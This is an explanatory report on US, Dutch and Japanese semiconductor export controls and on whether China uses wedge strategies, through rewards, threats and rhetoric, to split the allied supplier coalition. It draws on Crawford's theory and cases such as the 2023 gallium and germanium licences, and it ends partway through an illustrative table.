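# How China tries to divide Western allies over export controls, and how the allies can hold together

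## Export controls on chips and why they need several countries

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced computer chips and of the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of their own machines in 2023. All three governments cite security, and Washington points above all to the use of advanced chips in weapons and military artificial intelligence (AI). Beijing calls the controls an abuse of security law that holds back Chinese industry. No single country makes everything a modern chip factory needs, so the restrictions work only while the main supplier countries have similar rules. China therefore has a reason to draw some of those countries away from the rest.

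An export control forbids selling a listed item abroad, or selling to a listed buyer, without a government licence. Officials put items on a control list, usually based on their technical performance, and buyers on a restricted-buyer list, such as the American Entity List, the best known. Most of the items in this dispute are dual-use, which means they are goods, materials, programs or techniques with both civilian and military uses.

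How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends largely on how officials treat the applications. They can weigh each sale case by case, or they can apply a presumption of denial, which means they refuse by default. A presumption of denial amounts to a ban in practice, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Two countries can therefore publish the same control list and still let very different quantities of goods through. Outsiders may not notice, since a government can change its review policy without announcing it.

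The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, gives the fullest official statement of the military case for the controls in its 2024 rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. Denser chips fit more computing power into an autonomous weapon. They also run the supercomputers engineers use to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the large AI models that can sift intelligence quickly enough to be useful in battle. BIS adds that the chips can be used to surveil minorities and dissidents.

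*MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, gives a further reason why chipmaking machines matter. Chips fail or become obsolete within a few years, so a country that relies on smuggled chips must keep smuggling them, whereas a country with its own production lines can make replacements indefinitely.

### Who makes what

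A chip is designed, fabricated, and then assembled and tested. Most of the argument among allies concerns fabrication, in which a factory builds circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon. Several of the steps are chokepoints, meaning only a few firms or countries can perform them.

Lithography is the tightest chokepoint. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive film, and shorter wavelengths generally draw finer lines. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The older generation uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image, while "dry" machines don't use water. ASML leads here too, but two Japanese companies also compete, with Nikon selling immersion machines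 and Canon selling simpler ones. In 2019 Dutch and Japanese firms together held more than 99 per cent of the world market for the main types of lithography machine, according to CSIS. ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for its precision optics, which gives Germany a chokepoint of its own.

Chipmaking also requires tools other than lithography machines. Japan's Tokyo Electron dominates the equipment that applies and develops the light-sensitive film, and Japanese firms supply much of the ultra-pure chemicals used in chipmaking. American companies, chiefly Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are strongest in deposition (laying down thin films), etching (cutting them away) and process control (measuring the result). They have no serious foreign rival in some of these categories. CSIS counted eleven types of advanced American tool that had no foreign substitute in 2022, but judged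 the Dutch and Japanese chokepoints stronger than the American ones.

Chip manufacturers buy the tools and sell the finished product. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced processors, including those that American companies design for AI, so an American rule on AI chips needs TSMC's compliance. Taiwan's government announced its support soon after the first rules came out. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea lead in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. All three companies also own factories in China, which gives their home governments something to lose.

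### Backfill

Backfill means one supplier's sales that replace those another supplier is no longer allowed to make. A small example shows why it worries governments. Suppose Chinese factories want 100 etching machines a year and buy 50 from country A, 30 from country B and 20 from country C, and any of the machines would do the job. Country A then bans its firms from selling the machines to China.

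| What B and C do | Machines China gets | China's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep selling what they sold before | 50 | 50 |
| B holds steady, C sells 25 more | 75 | 25 |
| Both expand until they fill the gap | 100 | 0 |
| Both stop as well | 0 | 100 |

If B and C fill the gap, A's firms have given up half the market and China has lost only some time. If B and C promise not to backfill, they give up only sales they never had. A promise to stop selling altogether is much harder to obtain, because they would lose their existing customers.

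The number of supplier countries that must restrict the same items depends on the tool. Only the Netherlands supplies EUV machines, so a Dutch refusal is enough. For most etching and deposition tools, the United States, Japan and sometimes others must act together. Even where American firms had no rival in 2022, that could have changed. CSIS argued that Dutch and Japanese firms had stayed out of those niches because development cost billions of dollars and the likely market share was small. With the Americans shut out of China, the same investment might have become profitable. CSIS estimated that China would have needed decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Those figures are a judgement rather than the output of a model, and a year or two looks fast for such complex machines, but the incentive to replace American suppliers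 is real.

### How the present controls arose

The first step came in 2018, before the present system, when the first Trump administration began pressing the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China. From 2019 the Dutch government granted no licences for them, and ASML has never delivered one to China.

On 7 October 2022 BIS went much further, at first acting alone. It restricted advanced AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. Chipmakers label generations of technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. The rules covered production of processors at 16 nanometres or less, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, and storage memory with 128 layers or more. Eleven types of tool were used only for this advanced production, and exporters needed a licence to supply them to any factory in China. BIS would presume denial if the factory's owner was Chinese, and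 review applications case by case if the owner came from a trusted country. Tools used for both old and new processes needed a licence only if the factory made advanced chips. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, therefore lost access to both kinds of tool for its 14-nanometre plants, but could still buy the general-purpose kind for its 28-nanometre plants. Taiwanese and South Korean companies received one-year authorisations to keep equipping their factories in China.

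Washington had consulted its allies but did not wait for them. According to CSIS, this was because Chinese firms were already buying tools as fast as they could in expectation of controls, and because the Biden administration wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself.

In late January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to join the American controls. Some officials preferred the word "understanding" to "deal", and nobody published a text, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan would not sell China replacements for the American tools, and that they would restrict their own advanced lithography machines, which was the more expensive promise. CSIS inferred the rest from the American rules and Dutch law, and expected the restrictions to start at immersion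 DUV.

The national rules confirmed most of that guess. Japan's took effect in July 2023 and added 23 kinds of chipmaking tool to its control list, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. They do not name China, but exporters need individual licences for every destination outside a group of about forty trusted countries and territories, which does not include China. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September 2023 and covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, but not two slightly older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

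BIS closed that gap itself. In October 2023 it issued two more rules. One tightened the thresholds for AI chips, and the other, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), added more tools. BIS also began to restrict shipments of the two older ASML models because they contain American parts. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) reports that members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and that ASML struggled with two separate licensing systems. In September 2024 the Dutch government put both models under its own licence requirement. Reinette Klever, then the trade minister, gave Dutch security as the reason in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). ASML's *Statement regarding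 Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains that the company would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington. The move mainly changed which government decided on licences and made little difference to Chinese buyers.

The United States made its largest extension of the controls in December 2024. BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made tools, and added 140 entries to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers, chip factories and investment companies.

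Each delay between announcing a control and enforcing it gave Chinese firms time to stockpile. More than seven months passed between the January 2023 understanding and the Dutch rule, and ASML told its Chinese customers not to expect the newly restricted machines after the end of 2023. ASML's sales give some idea of the scale. Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls*, written after the 2023 rules, put China's share of those sales at 49 per cent. ASML expects a share of about 20 per cent in 2026, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). This comparison overstates the effect of stockpiling, because much of what China bought was uncontrolled equipment for making older chips, and demand for AI chips has since increased ASML's sales elsewhere.

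### How American rules reach foreign goods

The dispute over the two ASML models centred on the de minimis threshold, the share of controlled American content below which a foreign-made product falls outside American export rules. The threshold is 25 per cent of the product's value for most goods bound for China, but BIS has set it at zero for certain chipmaking tools, so a single American component can bring a Dutch or Japanese machine under American law.

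The foreign direct product rule reaches further, because the product need not contain any American part. The United States claims authority over a foreign-made item if the maker used American technology, software or equipment to produce it. BIS does not apply this to everything; it specifies combinations of item, destination and buyer. The version of December 2024 works as follows for an etching machine built in South Korea:

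1. The machine contains at least one chip, as all such machines do.
2. Some factory made that chip, and nearly every chip factory in the world uses American tools.
3. BIS therefore presumes that the machine contains a product of American technology, and expects the seller to rebut the presumption or act on it.
4. If the machine is of a listed type and its destination is China, or a factory that BIS has marked on the Entity List, the seller may need an American licence.

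The rule generally exempts sellers in a list of countries whose governments can control the key tools themselves. Japan and the Netherlands are on the list, but South Korea and Taiwan are not. For tools that need a licence for the whole of China, BIS also does not apply its own licence requirement where another country has adopted equivalent controls. An ally can therefore keep American officials out of its companies' business by imposing much the same restriction itself, roughly as the Dutch did in September 2024.

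Companies have faced large penalties for getting these rules wrong. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how two German subsidiaries of Bosch, the engineering group, made sensors and automotive software in plants that relied on products of American technology. They sold these goods for use by Huawei, the Chinese electronics company on the Entity List. In June 2026 BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million because the goods had needed American licences, even though they were made in Germany. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million. It had moved some assembly and testing to South Korea after a customer was added to the Entity List, and had wrongly treated the resulting tools as foreign-made under the de minimis rules.

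### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot do this work

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser successor of the Cold War committee CoCom, has been a forum for common control lists since 1996. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Russia, but not China. Members agree on a list of dual-use items, and each commits to requiring export licences for them.

The list itself misses the machines at issue. It covers a lithography machine if the wavelength of its light is shorter than 193 nanometres, or if the smallest feature it can draw, by a set formula, is 45 nanometres or less. The formula multiplies the wavelength by 0.35 and divides by the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens gathers:

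smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

For an EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, the formula gives a resolution of about 14 nanometres, well inside the controls. The best immersion DUV machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres with an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 50 nanometres, so both their wavelength and their resolution put them outside the controls. But the formula doesn't account for multiple patterning, in which a factory exposes the same layer several times to draw much finer lines. SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines this way.

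Members could correct this only by consensus, and Russia has blocked updates to the list since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as Hogan Lovells notes in *EU updates dual-use control list*. Expelling Russia would not solve everything, because even a perfect list would only determine which sales need a licence. Under the founding documents, each member decides alone whether to grant one.

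Governments have worked around the blockage with national lists. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden have adopted lists that differ in wording, legal form and coverage. In November 2025 the European Union added some of these items, including immersion DUV machines, to its common list, so the licence requirement for them now applies in every member state. ASML wrote in its 2025 annual report that nothing changed for the company, because its machines already needed a Dutch licence.

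### The rules at the end of 2026

The United States still requires a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, but in January 2026 BIS eased the rules for certain chips, moving them from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review under strict conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November it tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting computing power abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a set threshold. American suppliers of chipmaking tools remain shut out of Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend the Entity List to any company at least half owned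 by listed ones, but Washington suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade agreement with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

The Dutch government allows no EUV sales to China. It requires licences for immersion DUV machines from the NXT:1970i upwards and, since 2025, for certain measuring and inspection systems. It decides case by case and insists that the requirement is "not an export ban". Japan requires licences for its listed tools, including advanced lithography machines. On paper, the three countries' rules now cover much the same new high-end equipment.

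The allies' controls differ on less advanced machines. The Dutch measure does not cover dry DUV machines, and a case-by-case policy allows approval of immersion machines for factories that make older chips. CNAS wrote in April 2026 that allied firms could still sell Chinese buyers older lithography machines capable of producing AI chips. Buyers can use a machine to make products other than those they declared, and multiple patterning makes the gap between older and advanced processes smaller than their labels suggest.

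The other difference concerns lithography machines already in China, which need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates. American toolmakers are barred from servicing their most advanced products there, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China*. The Dutch government instead requires a licence for parts and updates on restricted machines, according to Digital Watch's *Netherlands aligns with US on ASML export restrictions*. Bits&Chips relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch would let ASML's servicing licences for its best immersion machines lapse at the end of the year. Whether or not those licences lapsed, CNAS found ASML still servicing equipment in China in April 2026. A pending American bill, the MATCH Act, would forbid ASML to service machines already sold there.

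ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has defended the visits on security grounds, warning that if a company stops servicing its machines, it no longer knows where they are or what their owners make with them. CNAS in effect replies that the visits keep those machines running and teach Chinese engineers how they work. Both claims can be true, because servicing lets ASML observe the Chinese factories and also helps them produce chips.

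## What a wedge strategy is and how to recognise one

A wedge strategy is a policy meant to stop a hostile coalition from forming or to detach a member from it. It involves at least three countries: the divider, which carries out the strategy; the target, which is the coalition member it tries to move; and the main rival, which it wants to isolate. In the dispute over chips, China would be the divider and the United States the main rival, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are possible targets. China is using a wedge strategy if it seeks Dutch goodwill at Washington's expense, but courting the Netherlands only to sell more cars there is ordinary diplomacy.

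Most research on wedge strategies builds on the work of Timothy Crawford, a political scientist at Boston College. Crawford distinguishes four goals a divider may have, which *Soft wedging* (Wang and Li, 2025) lists in its review of the field. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Crawford's term | What the divider wants | What it could mean for chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Realignment | The target changes sides | Dutch firms help China build its own lithography machines |
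| Dealignment | The target becomes neutral | The Hague drops its licence requirement |
| Disalignment | The target stays in the coalition but cooperates less | The Hague keeps the requirement and approves more sales |
| Prealignment | The target never joins | Seoul declines to restrict its toolmakers |

Disalignment is the hardest of these to detect, because the target can do it by quietly changing its licensing policy. It also requires the least of the target, which can still call itself a loyal ally.

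### Why rewards should divide better than threats

Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argued that the wedges most likely to matter rely on selective accommodation, meaning concessions that a divider offers to one member of the opposing side and withholds from the main rival. He developed the idea in *The Power to Divide* (2022) through eight studies of alliance diplomacy around the two world wars. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

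1. Allies never have identical interests. Each has priorities that its partners don't share, and often a grievance against one of them.
2. A concession on something the target cares about gives it a reason to keep its distance from the main rival. It can also start a quarrel between the two.
3. A threat makes the divider look more dangerous. The target then puts a higher value on protection, and the main rival is the obvious protector.
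4. Rewards therefore tend to widen the gaps between allies, while heavy pressure tends to close them.

Scholars call it blowback when pressure drives the target closer to the main rival, as in the third step. This depends on whether the main rival can and will help. If China cuts off a mineral and Washington has none to spare, the target may decide that the alliance brings it trouble and little benefit. Crawford accepts that firm pressure can sometimes expose differences between allies, and claims only that rewards generally work better.

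His two cases from the late 1930s show that a wedge strategy's success depends heavily on what the divider can offer. Germany won over the Soviet Union in August 1939 with a share of Poland and a free hand in much of the Baltic. Britain and France could not match that without abandoning the countries they wanted to protect. Britain also tried to keep Italy away from Germany with concessions, but Italy entered the war on Germany's side in June 1940. Germany was preparing an attack while Britain was trying to prevent one, so a state's use of a wedge strategy is weak evidence of whether its aims are aggressive.

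Concessions vary in how much the divider gives up. Crawford calls a concession appeasement when the divider gives up a primary interest and compensation when it gives up a secondary one. The smallest concession is endorsement, in which the divider backs the target in a dispute that matters less to the divider than to the parties. Chinese support for European complaints about the reach of American export rules could come close to endorsement, although Beijing has a large stake of its own in those rules.

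At a June 2022 seminar hosted by CNA, a non-profit research organisation in Virginia, Crawford turned his theory into questions for policymakers. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022) records the discussion. A divider should ask how much harder the main rival would be to influence if the target moved closer to that rival, whether it can outbid the rival on the issues the target cares about most, and whether it can deliver the reward soon and without anyone else's consent. Crawford also advised dividers to consider modest goals and to check whether their own allies agree on who the main enemy is.

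China meets several of these conditions. One Dutch decision governs all sales of EUV machines, so China would gain a great deal by changing Dutch policy. Beijing has few formal allies to consult, and its ministries can release minerals or approve purchases on their own authority. It would be harder for China to offer the Netherlands more than Washington does. The obvious reward is sales for ASML, but Chinese factories were already buying every tool they could get, so Beijing could promise little more. The United States supplies components that ASML needs and protects the Netherlands through NATO.

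Crawford also warned against copying NATO's unanimity rule in Asia. Any NATO member can veto a joint decision, so a rival can paralyse the alliance by winning over a single state, even a very weak one. The countries that control chipmaking tools take no common vote, but a country that is the only maker of an essential machine has much the same blocking power in practice.

### Why states threaten anyway

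Many dividers have used threats, which is puzzling if threats drive enemies together. Yasuhiro Izumikawa, another political scientist, explains this choice through reward power, the ability to give a target something it wants. In Izumikawa's theory, dividers usually prefer rewards, but they turn to coercion when the target's close alignment with the main enemy poses a grave threat and they lack the reward power to split the two. Izumikawa examined this through American policy towards the Sino-Soviet alliance in the early Cold War. Pressure can work by forcing the target to ask its ally for more help than the ally wants to give. Andrew Taffer, a CNA analyst, said at the 2022 seminar that Washington had succeeded by applying pressure first and offering accommodation later.

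Crawford and Izumikawa disagree less than they seem to, because Crawford mainly compares how well rewards and threats work, while Izumikawa explains which one a state will choose. But if Izumikawa is right, the two methods are much harder to compare, because dividers would save threats for cases in which rewards had failed or had no chance. Threats would then have the worse record even where they were the best option left, just as intensive-care wards have more deaths than other wards.

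Reward power may not be essential, either. Wang and Li cite Yoo's research on China's lenient policy towards Japan in the 1950s. China had little to offer at the time, but Yoo argues that offering rewards could still work because Japan was open to cooperation and not yet strongly committed to the United States.

The chip dispute seems to meet both of Izumikawa's conditions for coercion. First, a united group of suppliers could do enormous damage to China's economy. China spent more than $350 billion on imported semiconductors in 2020, more than it spent on imported oil, according to CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, written in spring 2023. Second, Beijing can offer the allies few rewards that they do not already enjoy. On this theory, we would expect China to threaten the allies even if Chinese officials knew that threats often backfire.

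### The record of Chinese and Russian attempts

The CNA seminar also introduced a study by Taffer and two colleagues, David Wallsh and Dmitry Gorenburg. To their knowledge, it was the first systematic assessment of present-day wedge strategies. They studied Russia's relationships with Germany (2014–2018), Greece (2018–2019) and Turkey (2016–2019), and China's with South Korea (2013–2017), Australia (2016–2021) and the Philippines (2016–2021). In each case they examined the means Moscow or Beijing used and whether these loosened the ally's ties to the United States or its other allies.

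The study found one clear success, in which Russia used arms sales to divide Turkey from the rest of NATO. Russia and China both seemed to prefer rewards, but when rewards failed they often turned to heavier methods, with Russia tending towards subversion and China towards open coercion. Some of the coercion backfired, and the study gives Australia as an example. China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and coal from 2020, and in September 2021 Australia agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. The restrictions were hardly the only reason for that decision, since Australian governments had been growing more wary of Beijing for years.

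Six cases can show that a wedge sometimes works and that coercion sometimes backfires, but they cannot give a reliable success rate. Even if the six were a random sample, with one success the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from less than 1 per cent to about 64 per cent. They were not a random sample, and none concerned a group of countries trying to withhold technology. The finding that rewards generally work better than coercion is also subject to Izumikawa's problem, because the study found that China and Russia often resorted to coercion after rewards had failed.

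The verdict on each case also depends on what counts as success. China punished South Korea economically for hosting THAAD, an American missile defence system. South Korea kept the system, so China failed if its goal was to have it removed. But South Korea also issued a statement, known as the "Three Noes", that included a pledge not to form a three-way military alliance with the United States and Japan. If China wanted to prevent such an alliance, it got at least a promise.

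*Major Power Rivalry and Wedge Strategy of Concessions* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines economic aid from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to their rivals' allies. Its 2024 draft, a statistical analysis of data from 1960 to 2010, found that aid was higher when the foreign policy positions of the ally and its protector had moved further apart. The proposed explanation is that aid to a loyal ally might only strengthen the opposing side, so major powers wait until the ally and its protector disagree.

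This would suggest that China makes its best offers when Washington and an ally are already at odds. However, *Major Power Rivalry and Wedge Strategy of Concessions* measures attempts to divide allies, not their results, and it simply assumes that aid to a rival's ally is at least partly such an attempt. That assumption is reasonable for the Cold War but much less safe for China and the Netherlands, which have traded heavily with each other for reasons unrelated to the United States.

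### Dividing with words alone

Rewards and threats both require some sacrifice from the divider. Wang and Li describe a method that requires less, which they call soft wedging. The divider keeps an existing quarrel between allies alive through speeches, official statements and semi-official meetings. It offers no reward and makes no threat, and it can plausibly deny that it is interfering.

Their case is China's approach to Japan and South Korea, two American allies that have long quarrelled over Japan's colonial rule of Korea, the sexual enslavement of Korean women during the Second World War, and a group of islands that both claim. Washington has encouraged them to cooperate on security since the late 1990s. China reacted harshly to THAAD, but when Japan and South Korea agreed to share military intelligence in 2016, it objected and took no comparable action. Chinese officials relied on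 reminders of the past. In 2014 Xi Jinping spoke at Seoul National University about Japanese brutality towards both China and Korea. When South Korea's president went to Tokyo in 2023 to repair relations, a Chinese spokesperson criticised "exclusionary cliques" and expressed hope that closer ties would serve regional peace.

Wang and Li expect the divider to use soft wedging when its targets have bitter disputes and have not yet formed an alliance. The divider then has little need for measures that require large sacrifices, and open pressure might unite the targets against it.

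Chinese officials clearly said these things, but it is less clear that the remarks add up to a strategy. Wang and Li interviewed policy analysts from all three countries, and several of the Japanese and South Korean analysts believed that China was exploiting the disputes. But Wang and Li also interpret the hope for regional peace as veiled displeasure, and on that reading almost any polite remark could count as a wedge. China also tried to mediate when Japan and South Korea fell out over trade in 2019, which is odd if it wanted to divide them. Wang and Li do not claim that the rhetoric worked, and some of the people they interviewed attributed the slow progress of three-way cooperation to South Korean domestic politics.

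China used a similar approach in the chip dispute. Days after Japan published its draft controls in 2023, China's then foreign minister, Qin Gang, told his Japanese counterpart that the United States had once "brutally contained" Japan's own chip industry, referring to the 1980s trade conflict in which Washington pressed Tokyo to limit its chip exports. Japan, he said, "should not help a villain do evil". Qin was appealing to an old grievance between the target and the main rival, and he offered Japan nothing. The Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, went further and threatened the Dutch, telling a newspaper there that their controls would "not be without consequences", though he declined to say what those would be. CSIS, which quotes both men, thought the remarks were really aimed at South Korea, Germany and the European Union, which had not yet joined the controls.

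### Telling a wedge from what resembles it

Much of what China does in this dispute would make sense even if it did not want to divide anyone. After October 2022, for example, Chinese competition authorities slowed or blocked nearly all mergers involving American chip companies. That looks like plain retaliation, because it hurt the country that had imposed the controls. The cybersecurity review of Micron, the largest American memory chipmaker, is harder to classify, because a single measure can both punish the main rival and tempt a target. The review put about $3.3 billion of Micron's annual sales at risk. CSIS pointed out that Micron's South Korean competitors, Samsung and SK Hynix, stood to gain, and suggested that Beijing might be offering Seoul a reward for staying out of the controls.

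Bargaining can also look like a wedge strategy. China and an ally may exchange concessions on their own business, such as a lower tariff for a lower tariff, without involving the ally's relations with Washington. Companies also lobby for themselves. Chinese firms began courting toolmakers outside the United States as soon as the October 2022 rules came out, and they needed no instructions from Beijing, although heavy state support makes it harder to separate company from government. ASML, too, has commercial reasons to argue for looser rules.

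Sometimes an ally moves on its own by hedging, which means keeping its options open with two powers in case one proves unreliable. According to an analysis from the University of Maryland, uncertainty about the United States under the second Trump administration has pushed its Indo-Pacific allies towards hedging as insurance against abandonment, though they have not tried to position themselves midway between Washington and Beijing. China may benefit from this hedging without having caused it. Wang and Li argue that a state that merely watches its rivals drift apart is not wedging.

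Three questions can help an observer tell these cases apart:

1. Does China treat the allies differently from one another, or from the United States, in a way that their own conduct towards China does not explain?
2. Does China offer relief or a reward on condition that the ally distances itself from the United States?
3. Does the timing fit a decision that the coalition has just taken or is about to take?

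| | Different treatment | Relief tied to a break with Washington | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | Yes | Yes, openly or in private | Follows the coalition's decisions |
| Plain retaliation | Only according to what each country did | No, beyond a demand to undo the harm | Follows the harmful act |
| Bargaining | Often | No, tied to the ally's own concession | Follows the negotiation |
| Lobbying by firms | According to who sells what | No | Follows commercial need |
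| Hedging by the ally | None needed | No offer needed | Follows doubts about Washington |

Timing is the weakest of the three tests, since retaliation and a wedge would often happen at the same time. The second test is the strongest, but it is hard to apply to export controls. Beijing objects to an ally taking part in the controls, so a demand that the ally repeal its rule is both a normal response to an injury and a request to leave the coalition. Comparing countries helps. If China rewarded a supplier that had never joined, or eased pressure on one member for loosening its rules while keeping it on the others, retaliation alone would be a poor explanation. The tests also work badly on soft wedging, which attaches no conditions.

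### The gallium and germanium licences of July 2023

On 3 July 2023, China's Commerce Ministry and customs administration announced that exporters would need licences for gallium, germanium and related products. Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023) lists eight gallium items and six germanium items, with the controls taking effect on 1 August. Gallium is used in some semiconductors for phone chargers and electric vehicles, and germanium is used in fibre optics and solar cells for spacecraft. Both also have military uses.

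On paper, the measure fails the first test. Mayer Brown's *China imposes new export controls on two minerals* (2023) notes that the rule was not limited to any particular country, and that nobody yet knew how officials would decide on applications. Officials could still apply a neutral rule unequally, for example by making Dutch buyers wait months for a licence and South Korean buyers a week. Only the later record of licences could show whether they did.

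The public announcement also did not meet the second test. China gave national security and national interests as its reasons and did not offer the Netherlands or Japan easier access in return for dropping their controls. It may have made such an offer in private, but the possibility is not evidence that it did.

The timing looks more suggestive. The Dutch government published its rule on lithography machines on Friday 30 June, and China announced its new licences the following Monday. *Global Times*, a newspaper published by the Chinese Communist Party, mentioned the Dutch rule in its report on the licences, according to eeNews Europe's *China squeezes access gallium germanium*. But there were other possible triggers. Japan's controls were due to take effect later in July. Reports had also appeared on 27 June that Washington was considering tighter limits on AI chips, according to The China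 Project's *China to limit the export of two critical metals used in chips*. Officials can hardly have drawn up a list of fourteen items, with customs codes, over a weekend, so they probably prepared it earlier and then chose when to announce it.

Winston & Strawn's *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) interpreted the measure as a response to all the chip controls that the United States and its allies had imposed since 2022, which is the simplest reading. The licences showed every importing country that China could interrupt its supplies, which may have been meant to discourage others from joining the controls. Such deterrence overlaps with prealignment. But a rule that threatens every foreign buyer's supply also gives those buyers a common reason to find other suppliers, so on the evidence of July 2023 alone, it was a poor way to divide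 them.

### What Chinese documents reveal about intent

CSIS lists dividing the United States from its allies as one of five tactics in China's response to the October 2022 controls. Its evidence is mostly the statements by Qin and Tan and Chinese firms' approaches to foreign toolmakers. The policy documents it cites are mainly about dependence. In April 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer ZTE, which had violated American sanctions on Iran and then the terms of its settlement. ZTE nearly went bankrupt within months, and CSIS argues that the episode persuaded China's leaders to treat semiconductors as a matter of national security.

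The most frequently quoted passage is from an April 2020 speech in which Xi called for making international production chains more dependent on China, to create "powerful countermeasures and deterrent capabilities". In the translation CSIS uses, these capabilities are based on cutting off supply to foreigners. The Chinese sentence can also be read, perhaps more naturally, as describing a capacity to retaliate against foreigners who cut off supply to China. On either reading, the passage is good evidence that Xi wanted the means to coerce. But it does not mention splitting allies from the United States, and a country could want such means purely for deterrence.

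Predicting from documents what China will do is harder still. In the spring of 2023 CSIS judged that Beijing appeared to have decided against restricting exports such as rare-earth metals, because this would do more harm than good. A few months later China introduced export licences for gallium and germanium. The minerals were different, but this was the kind of step CSIS thought China had so far ruled out.

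Beijing says it is defending itself and open trade. It challenged the American controls at the World Trade Organization. South China Morning Post's *China curbs critical metal exports in retaliation for Western restrictions* reports its complaint that the Dutch rule abused export controls and disrupted free trade. OPB's *China imposes export controls on 2 metals used in semiconductors* (2023) quotes the Commerce Ministry as saying that the mineral licences would safeguard China's national interests. In Beijing's view, Washington built a coalition to hold back another country's industry, and China is asking the members to return to normal commerce. The complaint about free trade is hard to reconcile with China's own export licences, although Beijing would answer that it did not start the dispute. The claim of self-defence is more plausible, and it is compatible with a wedge strategy, because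 Crawford's theory predicts that threatened states will try to divide their opponents, as Britain tried to do with Italy.

Chinese industrial policy makes it harder for China to divide the allies with rewards. Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, proposed in 2023 that Chinese factories should buy Chinese equipment wherever possible, then equipment from America's allies, and American equipment only when they had no choice. In a second stage, Chinese products would replace all foreign equipment, including the allies'. Lu was not speaking for the government, but a State Council policy document of July 2020 similarly describes importing chipmaking equipment as something companies must do "temporarily". An ally that loosened its controls in exchange for Chinese orders would have to assume that those orders would end once Chinese firms could make the machines themselves.

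## Why an ally stays in a control coalition or leaves it

A control coalition is the group of supplier countries that must restrict the same items for the restriction to work. Every member gains if all restrict, but each can gain more by selling while the others restrict. Suppose, with invented figures, that three countries make similar machines. Each country that restricts its sales adds security worth 1 to all three countries and loses sales worth 2. If all three restrict, each gains 3 in security and loses 2 in sales, for a net gain of 1. But a country that keeps selling while the other two restrict gains 2 and loses nothing. If every government reasons this way, nobody restricts and nobody gains, which economists call a collective action problem. Backfill makes the problem worse, because the country that keeps selling can also take its partners' customers.

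The Micron dispute came close to this pattern. In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying the American company's memory chips, and the South Korean government did not stop Samsung and SK Hynix from filling the gap. Robert Rogowsky (2026), a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, calls this an "uncomfortable free-rider scenario" in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge*, meaning that one ally's companies benefit from another ally's punishment.

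Export controls also cost some allies far more than others, unlike in the invented example, where the costs are more even. A ban on lithography exports costs the Netherlands a great deal and Canada almost nothing, so each ally has to work out its own position.

### An ally's choice as a sum

An ally stays in the coalition if:

security benefit + compensation + American penalty for leaving > lost sales + (probability of Chinese retaliation × damage) + Chinese reward for leaving

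The security benefit here is only the part that would be lost if this ally left. For the Netherlands, that is nearly all the benefit of keeping EUV machines out of China, while for a country whose products add little to China's capabilities, it is close to zero. Compensation is whatever the United States or other members give the ally for staying. The penalty for leaving could be a tariff, or American licence rules that apply directly to the ally's companies.

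The table shows an invented ally in three situations.

| | Starting case | Retaliation more likely | Compensation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security benefit | 3 | 3 | 3 |
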